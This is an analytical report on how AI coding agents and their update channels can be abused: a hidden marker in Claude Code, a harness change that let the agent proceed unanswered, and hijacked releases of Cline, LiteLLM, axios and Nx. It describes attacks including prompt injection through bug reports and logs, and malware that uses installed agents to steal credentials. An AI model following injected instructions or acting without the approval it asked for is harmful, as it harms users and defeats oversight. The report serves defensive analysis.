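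Observing the program's traffic probably wouldn't have revealed the marker. Thereallo's own computer had no gateway address, so the program would have produced the ordinary sentence there. A tracker like Zechner's, which recorded what each version sent from one account, would also have missed the marker unless its owner happened to use a matching address or time zone. But every customer had the same file, so one person reading the code was able to expose the marker to everybody, although that took nearly thirteen weeks.

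Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, confirmed the marker on X within about a day. He called it "an experiment we launched in March", meant to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said the team had since introduced stronger protections, had been meaning to remove the marker for a while, and would do so in the next day's release. He may have said March because the work began before the 2 April release.

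His explanation fits the code well, since the lists contain the domains of resellers and the names of AI laboratories. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) suggests that American export controls imposed on 12 June may have prompted the marker, but Anthropic had shipped it ten weeks earlier. Malwarebytes also notes that by 7 July Anthropic had published no detailed account of what happened. An Anthropic spokesperson had defended the company's campaign against distillation to the Washington Post, saying that Anthropic continued to "speak openly" about what it was seeing, but the quoted statement did not address the marker.

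Anthropic could have told users in general terms that prompts might include information about their gateway, as Schmalbach suggests, without revealing which characters to look for. This would have made resellers more suspicious and the marker somewhat less effective, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff for informing everyone else. Thereallo argues that Anthropic could have gone further by sending the same information in a documented field and mentioning it in the release notes, but a reseller that read those notes would have defeated the purpose by deleting the field.

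The marker was also imprecise. An engineer in Germany whose employer ran a gateway on Alibaba's cloud would have matched the domain list, while a reseller could have avoided all three checks by using a different domain and telling its customers to change their time zone.

### The ban at Alibaba and the official alert

On 2 July, Alibaba told its employees that Claude Code carried "back-door risks" and that they could not use it at work from 10 July. *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026) quotes the internal notice. Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published the article. This helps explain the newspaper's access to the notice but also gives it an interest in the story.

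Alibaba had other reasons to stop using the tool. In June, Anthropic had told US senators that Alibaba was distilling its models, and one of Alibaba's domains was on the hidden list. Belanger recounts that a source told Reuters Alibaba could face legal trouble if Anthropic caught it breaking the terms of use. Alibaba also had its own coding tool, Qoder, to promote, and Outlook Business' *Alibaba Bans Claude Code After Anthropic's 'Theft' Allegations* reports that it told staff to switch to it.

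Reuters' *China asks users to update Claude Code over 'backdoor' security risk* (2026) reports that China's National Vulnerability Database, which the industry ministry runs, issued a public warning on 8 July about Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. According to the warning, these versions had a built-in monitoring mechanism that could send users' location and "identity-related identifiers" to remote servers without their consent. The agency told organisations to check their machines at once and either uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to one without the code. It also recommended tighter control of the outside connections that coding tools make.

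The agency's advice treated the problem as a defect in certain versions that a newer version could fix. Alibaba banned the tool altogether, after Shihipar had promised to remove the marker, so it seems to have objected to the supplier as well as the code. To remove the hidden change, a customer who follows the agency's advice has to accept another update from the company that hid it. Alibaba's ban avoids that, but its employees still need a coding tool, and Qoder also comes from a supplier.

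In a commentary, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the incident the "Trojan horse" of the AI era and accused Western politicians of hypocrisy for making similar claims about Chinese models without evidence. The charge of a double standard has merit, since few people in Washington would have called it an experiment if a Chinese tool had secretly flagged American users. But Global Times also argued that China needs its own tools at every level, which doesn't follow from a marker that sent three bits.

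### Was it a backdoor?

"Covert signal" would be more accurate than "backdoor", which normally means a hidden way to get into a system or control it. The published function read two settings on the user's computer and altered a sentence, but it gave no such access or control and accepted no commands from outside.

The researchers who examined the code were mostly careful in how they described it. Thereallo wrote that it was "not a malicious feature". Schmalbach called it "covert route fingerprinting" rather than proven spyware. *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, found insufficient evidence of spyware or code theft, although it accepted the phrase "backdoor risk". The Washington Post (2026) used stronger language, writing that Anthropic had deployed software "to spy on" customers in China.

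The agency's claim about location is partly right. A time zone can suggest that a user is in China, but it's weak evidence because anyone can change it, and it can't identify a city because people across most of China use the same one. Schmalbach confirmed that the function didn't look up the user's IP address or check for a VPN.

The claim about identity is harder to assess. The marker doesn't identify a person. At most, it suggests that someone's gateway belongs to, say, a company with "zhipu" in its address. But the code that Thereallo published shows that Claude Code placed the date line alongside a plain-English sentence that gave the user's email address if the program had one. Although the marker didn't depend on that sentence, anyone who received a prompt with both could connect the three answers to a named person. The agency may have had this in mind, or it may have described the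 gateway check loosely. As Reuters reported it, the warning didn't specify the identifiers.

What Anthropic did with the marks remains unknown. It could have counted them for research, used them to choose accounts for review, closed accounts automatically or given marked requests worse answers. Antiy considers these uses plausible but says nobody outside Anthropic can verify them.

Anthropic closed many Chinese users' accounts in the same days that the marker was discovered, according to a blogger whose article appears in Huxiu's *Claude Code 被曝用隐写术标记中国用户 引发隐私信任危机* (2026). He had lost one of his two paid accounts. The timing doesn't show that the marker caused the closures, because Anthropic has many other ways to recognise such customers, including payment details, and users who connected to it directly carried no mark.

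Antiy also compares the marker with *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year. The marked sentence reached the model as well as Anthropic's servers, so a model trained to recognise the unusual apostrophe could in principle have treated users whose prompts contained it differently. Antiy acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show that Claude does this. An outsider could test for it by giving the model the same tasks with plain and marked dates and comparing the results, but this wouldn't reveal a note that Anthropic had made on someone's account.

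The Reddit user who found the marker was more worried about the future. Gizmodo's *The AI Cold War Just Got Chillier* quotes him as writing "Today it's a timezone check" and warning that tomorrow it could be sabotage or theft. Anthropic could already ship any code it liked in an update, so the marker is mainly evidence that the company was willing to collect information from selected users, hide the method and leave it out of the release notes. Anthropic's own engineer admitted the marker, whereas Kaspersky denied the main accusations against it and the American government never published comparable proof. However, the information Anthropic collected was far less sensitive than the NSA files that passed through Kaspersky's software.

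### The agent that stopped waiting

Claude Code version 2.1.198, released on 1 July, changed what happened when the agent asked its user a question. Anyone who updated that day to get rid of the marker could have received this change without expecting it.

Claude Code has a tool called AskUserQuestion, which lets the model pause to ask the user for a decision. Before version 2.1.198, the agent waited until the user replied. In that version, if the user did nothing for 60 seconds, the harness replied in their place with a message that the user might be away from the keyboard and that the model should proceed. When the user returned, the screen showed the note "No response after 60s — continued without an answer".

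Suppose an agent tidying up a project asks whether to keep or delete old customer records while the user is away. After a minute, the model chooses for itself, and if it chooses deletion, it writes a command to delete them. In manual mode, the user might still have to approve the command, because AskUserQuestion is separate from the permission prompt. In auto mode, a classifier decides which commands to block, so the question might have been the only point when a person would have been involved.

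Alders (2026) gives the fullest account in *Claude Code*, and discloses that Claude wrote most of the text after his introduction. The timeline follows GitHub issue 73125, a complaint that a user named Aleksey Nogin filed early on 2 July. Within an hour, another user had posted a hidden setting that controlled the delay. The complaint eventually drew 143 comments and 384 thumbs-up reactions. Anthropic released version 2.1.199 on 2 July, and none of the 24 entries in its release notes mentioned the timeout. It reversed the change in version 2.1.200 on 3 July.

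The product under investigation wrote this account, which calls for some caution, but firmer sources support its main points. Anthropic says in its release notes that these questions "no longer auto-continue by default" and that users can turn on a timeout. Thariq Shihipar, the engineer who had explained the marker more than two weeks earlier, also admitted that he had made the original change without announcing it. "This was my change!" he wrote on the forum Hacker News. Users had complained to him that questions were holding up long jobs, and colleagues had liked the new behaviour. He apologised and said that the change should have been optional and in the release notes.

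He also wrote that he had never really intended AskUserQuestion as a safety gate, but realised that some users had come to treat it as one. His explanation is believable, and several people in the discussion said they had come back from a break to find a long job stuck on its first question. The case also shows that an update can remove a safeguard unintentionally, since the engineer was trying to prevent interruptions but took away what some customers saw as their last chance to stop a mistake.

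According to Alders, Nogin was using a Claude model hosted by Amazon, so his prompts were going to Amazon's servers. The change still reached him because it was in the harness. Claude Code doesn't normally fetch feature flags in sessions like his, which suggests that the new behaviour came with the program. A firm using the same version with its own open-weight model could have had the same problem if its model called the tool.

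The developer may also have removed the marker without announcing it. The Chinese agency treats 2.1.197, released on 30 June, as the first version without the marker. According to Alders, the notes for that release had a single line, about a new model.

### Trae and the telemetry switch

ByteDance built Trae from Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, and offered it free with access to leading AI models. In July 2025 a user published a test of Trae's network traffic, *Performance and telemetry analysis of Trae IDE, ByteDance's VSCode fork*. After the user turned off telemetry in the settings, the program kept contacting ByteDance's servers and sent some batches of data more often than before. TechRadar's *ByteDance AI tool Trae caught spying on users* reports roughly 500 network calls in seven minutes, which transferred around 26 megabytes.

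The tester reported that the data included details of the computer's hardware, the user name, lasting identifiers for the user and the machine, how long the editor had been in use, and the types of file that were open. This is much more than three bits, and the identifiers would let ByteDance recognise the same machine over time. The tester's list doesn't include the contents of source files. The volume of data doesn't show whether any were sent, since 26 megabytes could be a great deal of code or repeated status reports.

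Windows Central's *ByteDance clarifies concerns over Trae, its fork of Microsoft’s Visual Studio Code* reports that ByteDance responded to the concerns and that the test used an older version of Trae. One innocent explanation would be that the telemetry switch came from Microsoft's original editor and controlled only that editor's built-in reports. That would explain the traffic, but users who had turned telemetry off would still have reasonably believed that it was off.

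A second investigation makes it less likely that the first tester misread the traffic. For *Unveiling Trae*, the security company Unit 221B intercepted Trae's connections, examined the program and watched it run, and found that it sent data continuously to several ByteDance servers. This is good evidence that Trae collected a lot of data. But the evidence that turning telemetry off failed to stop the collection, and even increased some of it, comes mainly from the first tester's work with one version.

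Neither investigation shows why it happened. ByteDance might have made a mistake, as Moonshot apparently did with Kimi Code's telemetry switch, or decided that it wanted the data anyway. Amplifying's *Trae / Trae Agent* reports that ByteDance announced in August 2026 that it would merge the standalone Trae product into its Doubao platform.

### The three cases on the four-part test

| Case | Change after adoption | Chosen customers only | High privileges | Data sent back |
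|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's marker | Yes | Yes, through conditions in a file that everyone received | Barely used | Yes, three bits, if the gateway forwarded the prompt |
| The 60-second default | Yes | No evidence | Indirectly, through the agent's later commands | No evidence |
| Trae's telemetry | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Yes, with the effect of the switch less certain |

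The marker is the best evidence that a supplier has singled out customers without telling them. Anthropic used the method that is easiest to detect, giving everyone the same code, which then checked on each computer whether it applied. If the program had fetched the list of domains from a server, a researcher would have found the function but might not have found the domains.

None of the three cases shows a supplier using an engineer's file and shell access to steal source code or plant a program. The 60-second default comes closest to a supplier acting on a customer's machine, because it let the agent continue with the user's permissions when the user didn't answer. But the model determined the agent's next step, and Anthropic was trying to save people time.

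These cases show that a customer can't rule out undisclosed changes by choosing an American company, even one that presents itself as unusually careful about safety. They don't show that American suppliers are worse than Chinese ones. Claude Code is popular and closed, so many people take it apart, and a hidden feature in a less popular tool might go unnoticed for much longer.

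## Have outsiders taken over the update route?

Yes, in 2025 and 2026 outsiders put their own code into official releases of two coding agents, Amazon Q and Cline, and of two libraries that many AI tools use, LiteLLM and axios. The code in Amazon Q failed to run, and the Cline release installed an unwanted but legitimate program. The LiteLLM and axios releases contained working malware.

### What a stolen credential gives

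Suppliers often distribute command-line tools through a registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). To publish a new version, the supplier's build system sends it to the registry with a token, which works like a password. The registry can't tell who is using the token, so anyone who steals it can publish under the supplier's name, which customers already trust. Every machine that then installs the newest version will get the thief's.

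A careful user of postmark-mcp could have noticed that its publisher wasn't Postmark, but the same check wouldn't have protected Cline's users, because the publisher's name was correct.

A stolen credential gives a thief only the access it was set up to grant. An npm token, for example, doesn't let a thief change a supplier's feature flags or read the prompts on its model servers. But a new version of the tool published with that token can run commands with the user's permissions. Gumbley and Ryan warn in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that an attacker who controls a coding assistant could move from the engineer's machine to the systems that serve customers.

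### Amazon Q and Cline

In July 2025 an intruder added malicious code to the public source code of the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant. Amazon's build system automatically included the malicious code in version 1.84.0 of the extension. The intruder had obtained a GitHub token with more rights than it should have had, according to *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) from AWS, Amazon's cloud division. A syntax error stopped the malicious code from running. AWS revoked the token, withdrew the version and released a clean one. It didn't say how long 1.84.0 had been available or how many people had installed it.

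In its first notice, on 23 July, AWS said that someone had "attempted" the change and that it had not affected end users. By 25 July AWS had updated the notice to acknowledge that the malicious code had gone out with the extension. The first version was defensible in that nothing ran, but few readers would have guessed from it that the code was on customers' machines. Those customers were safe because the intruder had made a mistake, since none of Amazon's checks had stopped the release.

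Cline is an open-source coding agent. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool on npm. Cline replaced that version about eight hours later.

Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem* that an AI agent made the theft possible. In December, Cline had set up Claude to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and Claude could run shell commands while reading one, so a stranger could write a report that tricked Claude into running commands for them. The sorting job had few permissions, but it shared temporary storage with the job that published releases, so an intruder could use the first job to reach the second.

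Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported this to Cline privately on 1 January. Cline did nothing until he published his findings on 9 February, and then removed the vulnerable job within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its publishing tokens, but deleted the wrong one for npm. The management page it checked showed no active tokens. Eight days later, someone used the token that Cline had missed.

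The intruder added only an instruction to version 2.3.0, which npm runs during installation, to install OpenClaw as well. The main program file was identical to the previous version's, so a customer who compared the checksums of that file would have found nothing wrong. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads by the security company StepSecurity, and reports that Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

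Rizwan rightly stresses that OpenClaw is legitimate and that no user received malicious code, but these users had not asked for a second agent. More importantly, the same token would have let the intruder publish an altered version of Cline itself. Cline's extensions for code editors use separate credentials, and Rizwan reports that an audit of every release since December found no other unauthorised version.

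### LiteLLM and axios

Most agent tools include code from other people. A dependency is a package that a program needs to work, and the installer usually fetches it automatically, along with the package's own dependencies. An attacker who takes over a dependency can reach a tool's users without breaking into the company that makes the tool.

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call many models in the same way. A firm with its own copy of Kimi K3 could easily run it between its laptops and the server. On 24 March 2026, at 10:39 UTC, attackers published a malicious version on PyPI, and a second soon afterwards. Both searched the machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns that some people may have received these versions without choosing to install LiteLLM,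 because an agent framework or tool server they used depended on it.

The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, write in *Security Townhall Updates* that the project had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version and so picked up a compromised one. The scanner ran in the same environment as the credentials for publishing releases, and could read them.

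Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available and how many times they were downloaded. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, including 79 minutes before anyone reported a problem, and more than 119,000 downloads. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gives over 40,000 downloads.

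PyPI's figures seem more reliable, because it runs the registry and its numbers are consistent with each other. It puts LiteLLM's normal rate at about 1,700 installs a minute. Spread over 152 minutes, 119,000 downloads would be about 780 a minute, or 46% of the normal rate, which is plausible if the other users had requested a specific older version. Over 40 minutes, they would be nearly 3,000 a minute, far more than all versions together usually get. But many downloads come from automated builds, so the number of people or firms affected was probably much smaller than 119,000, and nobody has published it.

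LiteLLM's official ready-made server image was unaffected because it used pinned packages. A firm that instead installed the newest version from PyPI around midday might have had its cloud keys stolen.

Another mistake by the attackers exposed the malware. A bug made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed, and Trend Micro thinks nobody would have noticed it otherwise. FutureSearch, which first reported the problem to PyPI, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that someone closed the public bug report from the owner's account while hundreds of bots flooded it with junk. The attackers appear to have controlled the place where users would report the problem.

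A week later, a similar attack hit axios, a JavaScript library for sending requests over the web. Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat* reports that axios is downloaded over 300 million times a week and attributes the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group. The attackers spent about two weeks deceiving Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer, with a fake company that had its own Slack workspace and invented staff. During a video meeting, he installed what he took to be a missing update, which gave them control of his computer. Solar Designer (2026) reproduces Saayman's account in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*.

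The first malicious version appeared at 00:21 UTC on 31 March and the second around 01:00. Each installed a program that gave the attackers remote control of the machine. Users quickly noticed and filed reports, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete them until another member of the project contacted npm directly. npm removed both versions at 03:15.

No one has published a reliable count of those installations. Trend Micro saw signs of the attack at organisations in government, finance, healthcare and several other sectors. Datadog judged that the attack was unrelated to the campaign against LiteLLM, so two separate groups probably used the same general approach within eight days of each other.

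### Did the axios attack reach coding agents?

Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Code's source on the same day as the axios attack, TechSpot reported, and press coverage soon connected the two. VentureBeat called the attack the most immediate danger to the tool's users. ppb1701's *Do Not Blow Your Cover*, a blogger's commentary, says that anyone who installed or updated Claude Code through npm between 00:21 and 03:29 UTC may have received the malicious library, and advises them to search their package records for it.

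This claim is plausible but unconfirmed. Tech Jacks Solutions repeated it more firmly but attributed it to secondary reports. One technical reason to doubt it is that the npm package then contained Claude Code as one large JavaScript file. If Anthropic had already built axios into that file, installing Claude Code would not have fetched a fresh copy. The danger would instead have been that Anthropic's own build system downloaded the bad version. No public evidence shows that either happened.

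JFrog's *Cross-Platform Threat* lists malicious versions of two smaller npm packages with "openclaw" in their names. The best-documented link to a major agent involves OpenAI, where a build job downloaded and ran the malicious axios while it had access to the certificate that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac programs, including Codex. A thief with this certificate could have made their own program look like OpenAI's. OpenAI concluded from the order of events, in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), that the malware had probably not taken the certificate. It found no misuse but replaced the certificate anyway. It blamed its own settings, which had let the job use unpinned code and packages only minutes old.

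OpenAI had a second narrow escape in May, when malware from another hijacked library, TanStack, ran on two employees' computers. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the malware stole a limited amount of credential material from source code repositories that also held signing certificates. After the axios attack, OpenAI had begun setting its computers to block very new packages, but these two did not have the setting yet. OpenAI again found no misuse and replaced the certificates.

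Each replacement meant that older Mac versions of Codex would lose support and might stop working. A firm that had frozen Codex on its Macs to avoid unexpected changes had to accept a new version by 8 May and another by 12 June. In defending against a hijack, the supplier took away some of the customer's control over updates.

### Malware that borrows an installed agent

An attacker can also use a coding agent without changing it. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool unrelated to AI. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) describes how the malware looked for the command-line tools of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q and used them to help find things worth stealing. It then uploaded passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallet data to public GitHub pages.

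The attackers had stolen Nx's publishing token through a flaw in one of its automated GitHub jobs. In *S1ngularity*, an account from Nx, Strumpflohner says the malicious versions were live for four hours, while Kurmi (2025), writing for StepSecurity, says just over five. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* reports that the attackers took thousands of credentials, and compares their method to an older one in which intruders use trusted programs already on the machine.

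Nobody had tampered with Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q in this attack. Turning off their updates would not have helped, because the malware tried to use the file access they already had.

| Malicious release | What the attackers took over | Time live | Reach | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q 1.84.0, July 2025 | The agent | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | The code failed to run |
| Nx, August 2025 | An unrelated tool | 4 to 5 hours | Normally 4.6 million downloads a week | Theft of thousands of credentials |
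| Cline 2.3.0, February 2026 | The agent | About 8 hours | About 4,000 downloads | Unwanted installation of OpenClaw |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, March 2026 | A dependency | 2 hours 32 minutes (PyPI) or about 40 minutes (LiteLLM) | Over 119,000 downloads (PyPI) or over 40,000 (InfoQ) | Credential theft, number of victims unknown |
| axios 1.14.1 and 0.30.4, March 2026 | A dependency | 2 hours 54 minutes | Normally over 300 million downloads a week | Signs of infection in many industries |

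The weekly figures for Nx and axios measure the packages' popularity, not how many people received the malicious versions. Every malicious release with a known duration was gone within a day. This is the main argument for waiting before installing anything new.

### When an agent writes its own updates

Some commentators worry that outsiders could take over the update route without a stolen token, but no known attack has worked this way.

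Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote in December 2025 that he had merged 259 changes in the previous thirty days and that Claude had written every line. He also lets Claude read error logs, which can contain text from the public. Suppose someone hides an instruction in that text, and Claude follows it and adds a harmful line to Claude Code. If the reviewer misses the line, it goes out in the next release, and automatic updates install it on users' machines. Anthropic's code review therefore protects everyone who accepts those updates.

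The Cline case makes the first step believable, since that attack also began with an agent that read strangers' messages. But there the weakness exposed a publishing token, which let the thief issue a release without review. In the commentators' scenario, the harmful change would have to get past whoever approves the code, and presumably past automated tests.

The pace makes review harder. Cherny averaged more than eight changes a day, which together added about 40,000 lines and removed 38,000. A reviewer working at that speed could miss something small. But people also make mistakes in releases when no model is involved. ppb1701 quotes Cherny as saying that Claude Code's source became public because his team got one manual step wrong. Customers cannot judge how good the review is when the program is closed.

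### How this compares with antivirus

The SolarWinds attackers also reached customers through a trusted supplier. They stayed hidden for more than eight months, whereas someone caught each of the malicious releases above within days. These quick detections offer limited reassurance, because the table can't include attacks that nobody has noticed. LiteLLM's attackers might have stayed hidden much longer if their code had been better.

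Frequent releases help both attackers and defenders. When a tool gets several new versions a week, an extra, malicious one doesn't look odd, and machines that update at startup will install it the same day. They will also install the corrected version quickly, although the attacker will still have any passwords already stolen.

Long lists of dependencies increase the number of people whose accounts need protecting. Saayman didn't work for OpenAI, but his computer gave attackers a way into the job that signs OpenAI's programs. Dependencies can also weaken version pinning. A firm might pin its agent framework to a tested version, while the installer still installs the newest LiteLLM on each new machine.

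The biggest change may be that engineers' laptops often hold credentials for publishing software. Malware that gets into a hospital through its antivirus program can do terrible damage there, but the hospital's computers usually can't publish software to anyone else. People who use coding agents often can. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers steal publishing tokens from engineers' machines, use them to put malware into more packages, and steal more tokens from the people who install those packages. The theft from Trivy led to malicious releases of two packages, LiteLLM and telnyx. A firm infected by the LiteLLM malware might have found the copy of Kimi K3 on its server untouched, while an attacker held the token for sending updates to the firm's own customers.

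## Must users of an open-weight model run its developer's tools?

No. A firm can run Moonshot's Kimi K3 in a coding agent from Anthropic, an open-source project or several other suppliers, and Moonshot publishes instructions for doing so. This works because the model and the coding agent only need a common format for exchanging text. Antivirus customers don't have this choice. Kaspersky, for example, writes its signatures for its own scanning engine, so a customer who wants the signatures has to run the engine and accept updates to both.

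Choosing another company's harness removes the model developer's ongoing access to the laptop, but it usually gives that access to the other company.

### Who holds the update channel in each pairing?

Suppose a firm runs an open-weight model on its own server and its engineers let their coding tools update as usual. The weights and the harness may each come from Moonshot or another developer. The table uses Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, as the alternative to Moonshot's Kimi K3.

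| Weights | Harness | Example | Who can change the software on the laptops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's | Moonshot's | Kimi K3 in Kimi Code | Moonshot |
| Moonshot's | Another supplier's | Kimi K3 in Claude Code or OpenCode | Anthropic, or the publishers of OpenCode |
| Another developer's | Moonshot's | Inkling in Kimi Code | Moonshot |
| Another developer's | Another supplier's | Inkling in Codex | OpenAI |

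In every case, whoever supplies the harness controls the update channel, so a buyer that checks only where the model comes from can misjudge who is able to change the software on its machines. A firm that picked Inkling because it distrusted China, but ran it in Kimi Code, would be letting a Chinese company update a program with access to its source code. If the firm ran Kimi K3 in Claude Code instead, it would be using a Chinese model without giving Moonshot any way to change what happened on its laptops.

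Independent open-source harnesses such as OpenCode and Cline belong to no model developer, so their publishers may have less reason to favour one model or collect training data. But someone still has to publish the releases, and the hijacked version of Cline shows that an outsider can take over publishing for a few hours. A firm can also copy the source code and maintain its own version, so that it controls the updates. Alibaba did something similar when it built Qwen Code from Google's open-source Gemini CLI, and people who install Qwen Code now get their updates from Alibaba.

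When users rent the model instead of running it themselves, more companies are involved. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, Dubach (2026) describes keeping Anthropic's harness and sending its requests to Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, which passes requests to whichever company is running the chosen model. Anthropic could change the harness, OpenRouter handled his prompts, and the company running K3 could read those prompts and change the model.

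Some weaknesses are in the weights themselves, so they remain whichever harness a firm picks. According to Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, agents based on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than their American counterparts. Such an instruction might be hidden in a web page that the agent reads. This weakness is a good reason to be careful with those models, but it doesn't give DeepSeek an update channel, because DeepSeek has no more control over it than anyone else who can get text in front of the agent.

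### What the Chinese developers allow

Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, sells a subscription called the GLM Coding Plan that gives customers access to its hosted models. Its list of *Supported Tools* includes Claude Code, Codex and Cursor from American companies, several open-source harnesses, and Trae and Qoder from its Chinese rivals ByteDance and Alibaba. Z.ai accepts requests in Anthropic's and OpenAI's formats, so a tool built for either company's models can usually work with Z.ai's. The user enters a new server address, an API key (which identifies the customer's account) and the model's name.

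Moonshot's instructions are just as short. Kimi's *Use in third-party Coding Agents* tells customers to install Claude Code, skip Anthropic's login and set a few environment variables. A separate Kimi guide covers OpenCode. DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish instructions for connecting Claude Code to their hosted models. American suppliers support such connections too. Docker's *Moonshot AI* explains that Docker's agent tool has built-in support for Moonshot's models.

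So four Chinese developers have told their own customers how to use an American company's harness, Claude Code. They probably did this because they want to sell access to their models and many engineers already use Claude Code. If they saw a harness mainly as a way into customers' computers, it would be odd to direct those customers to another company's.

Developers do somewhat favor their own tools. Z.ai gives subscribers 1.5 times the usual allowance in its own harness, ZCode, so a customer who moves from ZCode to Claude Code gets a third less usage for the same money. Z.ai's *Overview* of the plan describes a promotion in September and early October 2026 that gave subscribers unlimited overnight use of one model in ZCode and another Z.ai tool, but only a doubled quota in other tools.

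Z.ai also forbids subscribers to use the plan in tools that aren't on its list. Moonshot's rule is unclear. Its guide first says subscribers can use Claude Code, Roo Code, OpenCode, OpenClaw and Hermes, but ends by limiting them to Kimi Code, Claude Code and Roo Code, and warns that using other tools may count as a violation. The separate guide to OpenCode suggests that the longer list is right, but a cautious customer might reasonably stick to the shorter one.

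These rules apply to subscriptions. A firm that runs its own copy of the weights doesn't need an account with the developer, so it can't lose one for using the wrong harness. The firm also decides when to change models. By contrast, Z.ai now sends subscribers' requests for GLM-5.2 to the newer GLM-5.3. Its setup example for Cline still lists "glm-5.2" as a name users can enter, so a subscriber who followed the example would get GLM-5.3 instead.

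A subscriber who switches from ZCode to another harness can still use some of Z.ai's tools. The plan includes tool servers for searching the web, reading web pages and interpreting images. If a user connects the web-search server to Claude Code, Z.ai supplies the tool's description and results, and may be able to change both. Switching harnesses therefore ends this access only if the user also leaves out the developer's extensions.

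### What people use

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many users of Kimi K3 run it in Kimi Code. As of 12 October, Amplifying's *Kimi Code CLI* (2026) counts 220 pieces of public work on GitHub that credit the tool, and ranks it 31st among the coding agents in its index. The count can't include uncredited or private work, so it would miss a company whose engineers use Kimi Code every day in private repositories.

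ZCode's users seem to be mostly Chinese. In a sample of public work that Amplifying (2026) could classify, 64% of the authors were based in China. The sample excludes private work and can't show how many customers of the GLM Coding Plan chose another harness. After China's official warning about Claude Code, analysts who spoke to Chang for *Beyond Claude Code* (2026) expected more Chinese firms to move to domestic tools. *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged* (Stan, 2026) lists Trae, Qoder, CodeBuddy and ZCode among those tools.

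Many firms can't run K3 themselves. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Featherless' *Kimi K3 in opencode, Claude Code and your coding agent*. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, and a server needs most of that in fast memory to answer at a useful speed. Featherless, which rents out access to open models, runs K3 for its customers and explains how to use it in five harnesses, none of them Moonshot's. These customers don't deal with Moonshot at all, but they have to trust Featherless with their prompts, and its standard plan gives them a shorter context window than the model can handle.

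Dubach's account suggests that people may become more attached to a harness than to a model. He changed the model but kept Claude Code because he had already used it heavily, his settings worked, and he knew where to find things. This is one person's experience, but it makes sense, because an engineer works in the harness all day and can change the model by editing one line in a settings file. If many people behave this way, their long-term relationship is with the company that controls the harness's updates.

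### What it costs to change harness

A model might do worse in an unfamiliar harness. Harnesses differ, for example, in how a model edits a file. Claude Code has it quote the exact text to replace and then supply the new text. Codex has it write a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add. A model trained mostly on one of these formats may make more mistakes with the other, and a failed edit slows the work even if the model corrects it.

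The harness can affect results. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, gave GPT-4 Turbo the same 300 programming problems in two harnesses. The model solved 18% of them with tools the researchers had designed for language models to view and edit files, and 11% with only an ordinary command line. Newer models probably cope better with plain tools. The experiment also compared a carefully designed harness with a basic one, so it doesn't show what a user would lose by moving from Kimi Code to another mature product.

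Published scores for K3 don't settle this either. Featherless cites 88.3 for K3 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, but notes that the two scores came from different harnesses. The half-point gap could come from the models, the harnesses or chance. To measure how much performance users lose by leaving Kimi Code, someone would have to run the same K3 weights on the same tasks, with the same limits on time and text, and change only the harness. A firm can do this with a few hundred of its own past tasks, and the results would be more informative for it than a public benchmark.

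When Dubach first used K3 in Claude Code, it felt very slow, although it had been fast in outside measurements. The cause could have been the harness, the routing service, the company running the model, or the model's long reasoning before it answered. Mixing suppliers makes such problems harder to diagnose, and each supplier can plausibly blame another.

One engineer may need an afternoon to change harnesses. A large company also has to move its hooks, permission rules, skills and plugins, check that the new tool logs what its auditors need, and teach people to use it. This work grows the longer the company uses one harness. It is still far less work than replacing a telephone network, and the company can run both harnesses side by side while it decides.

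### Sharma's argument about the rest of the stack

The comparison with telephone networks comes from Sharma, who argued in September 2026 that open weights make their holder more independent at one layer but increasingly dependent through the layers around it. Her main example is Ethiopia. In 2006 the Chinese telecoms company ZTE offered the country $1.5 billion in state credit to build a national network, without asking it to open up its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it eventually split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some.

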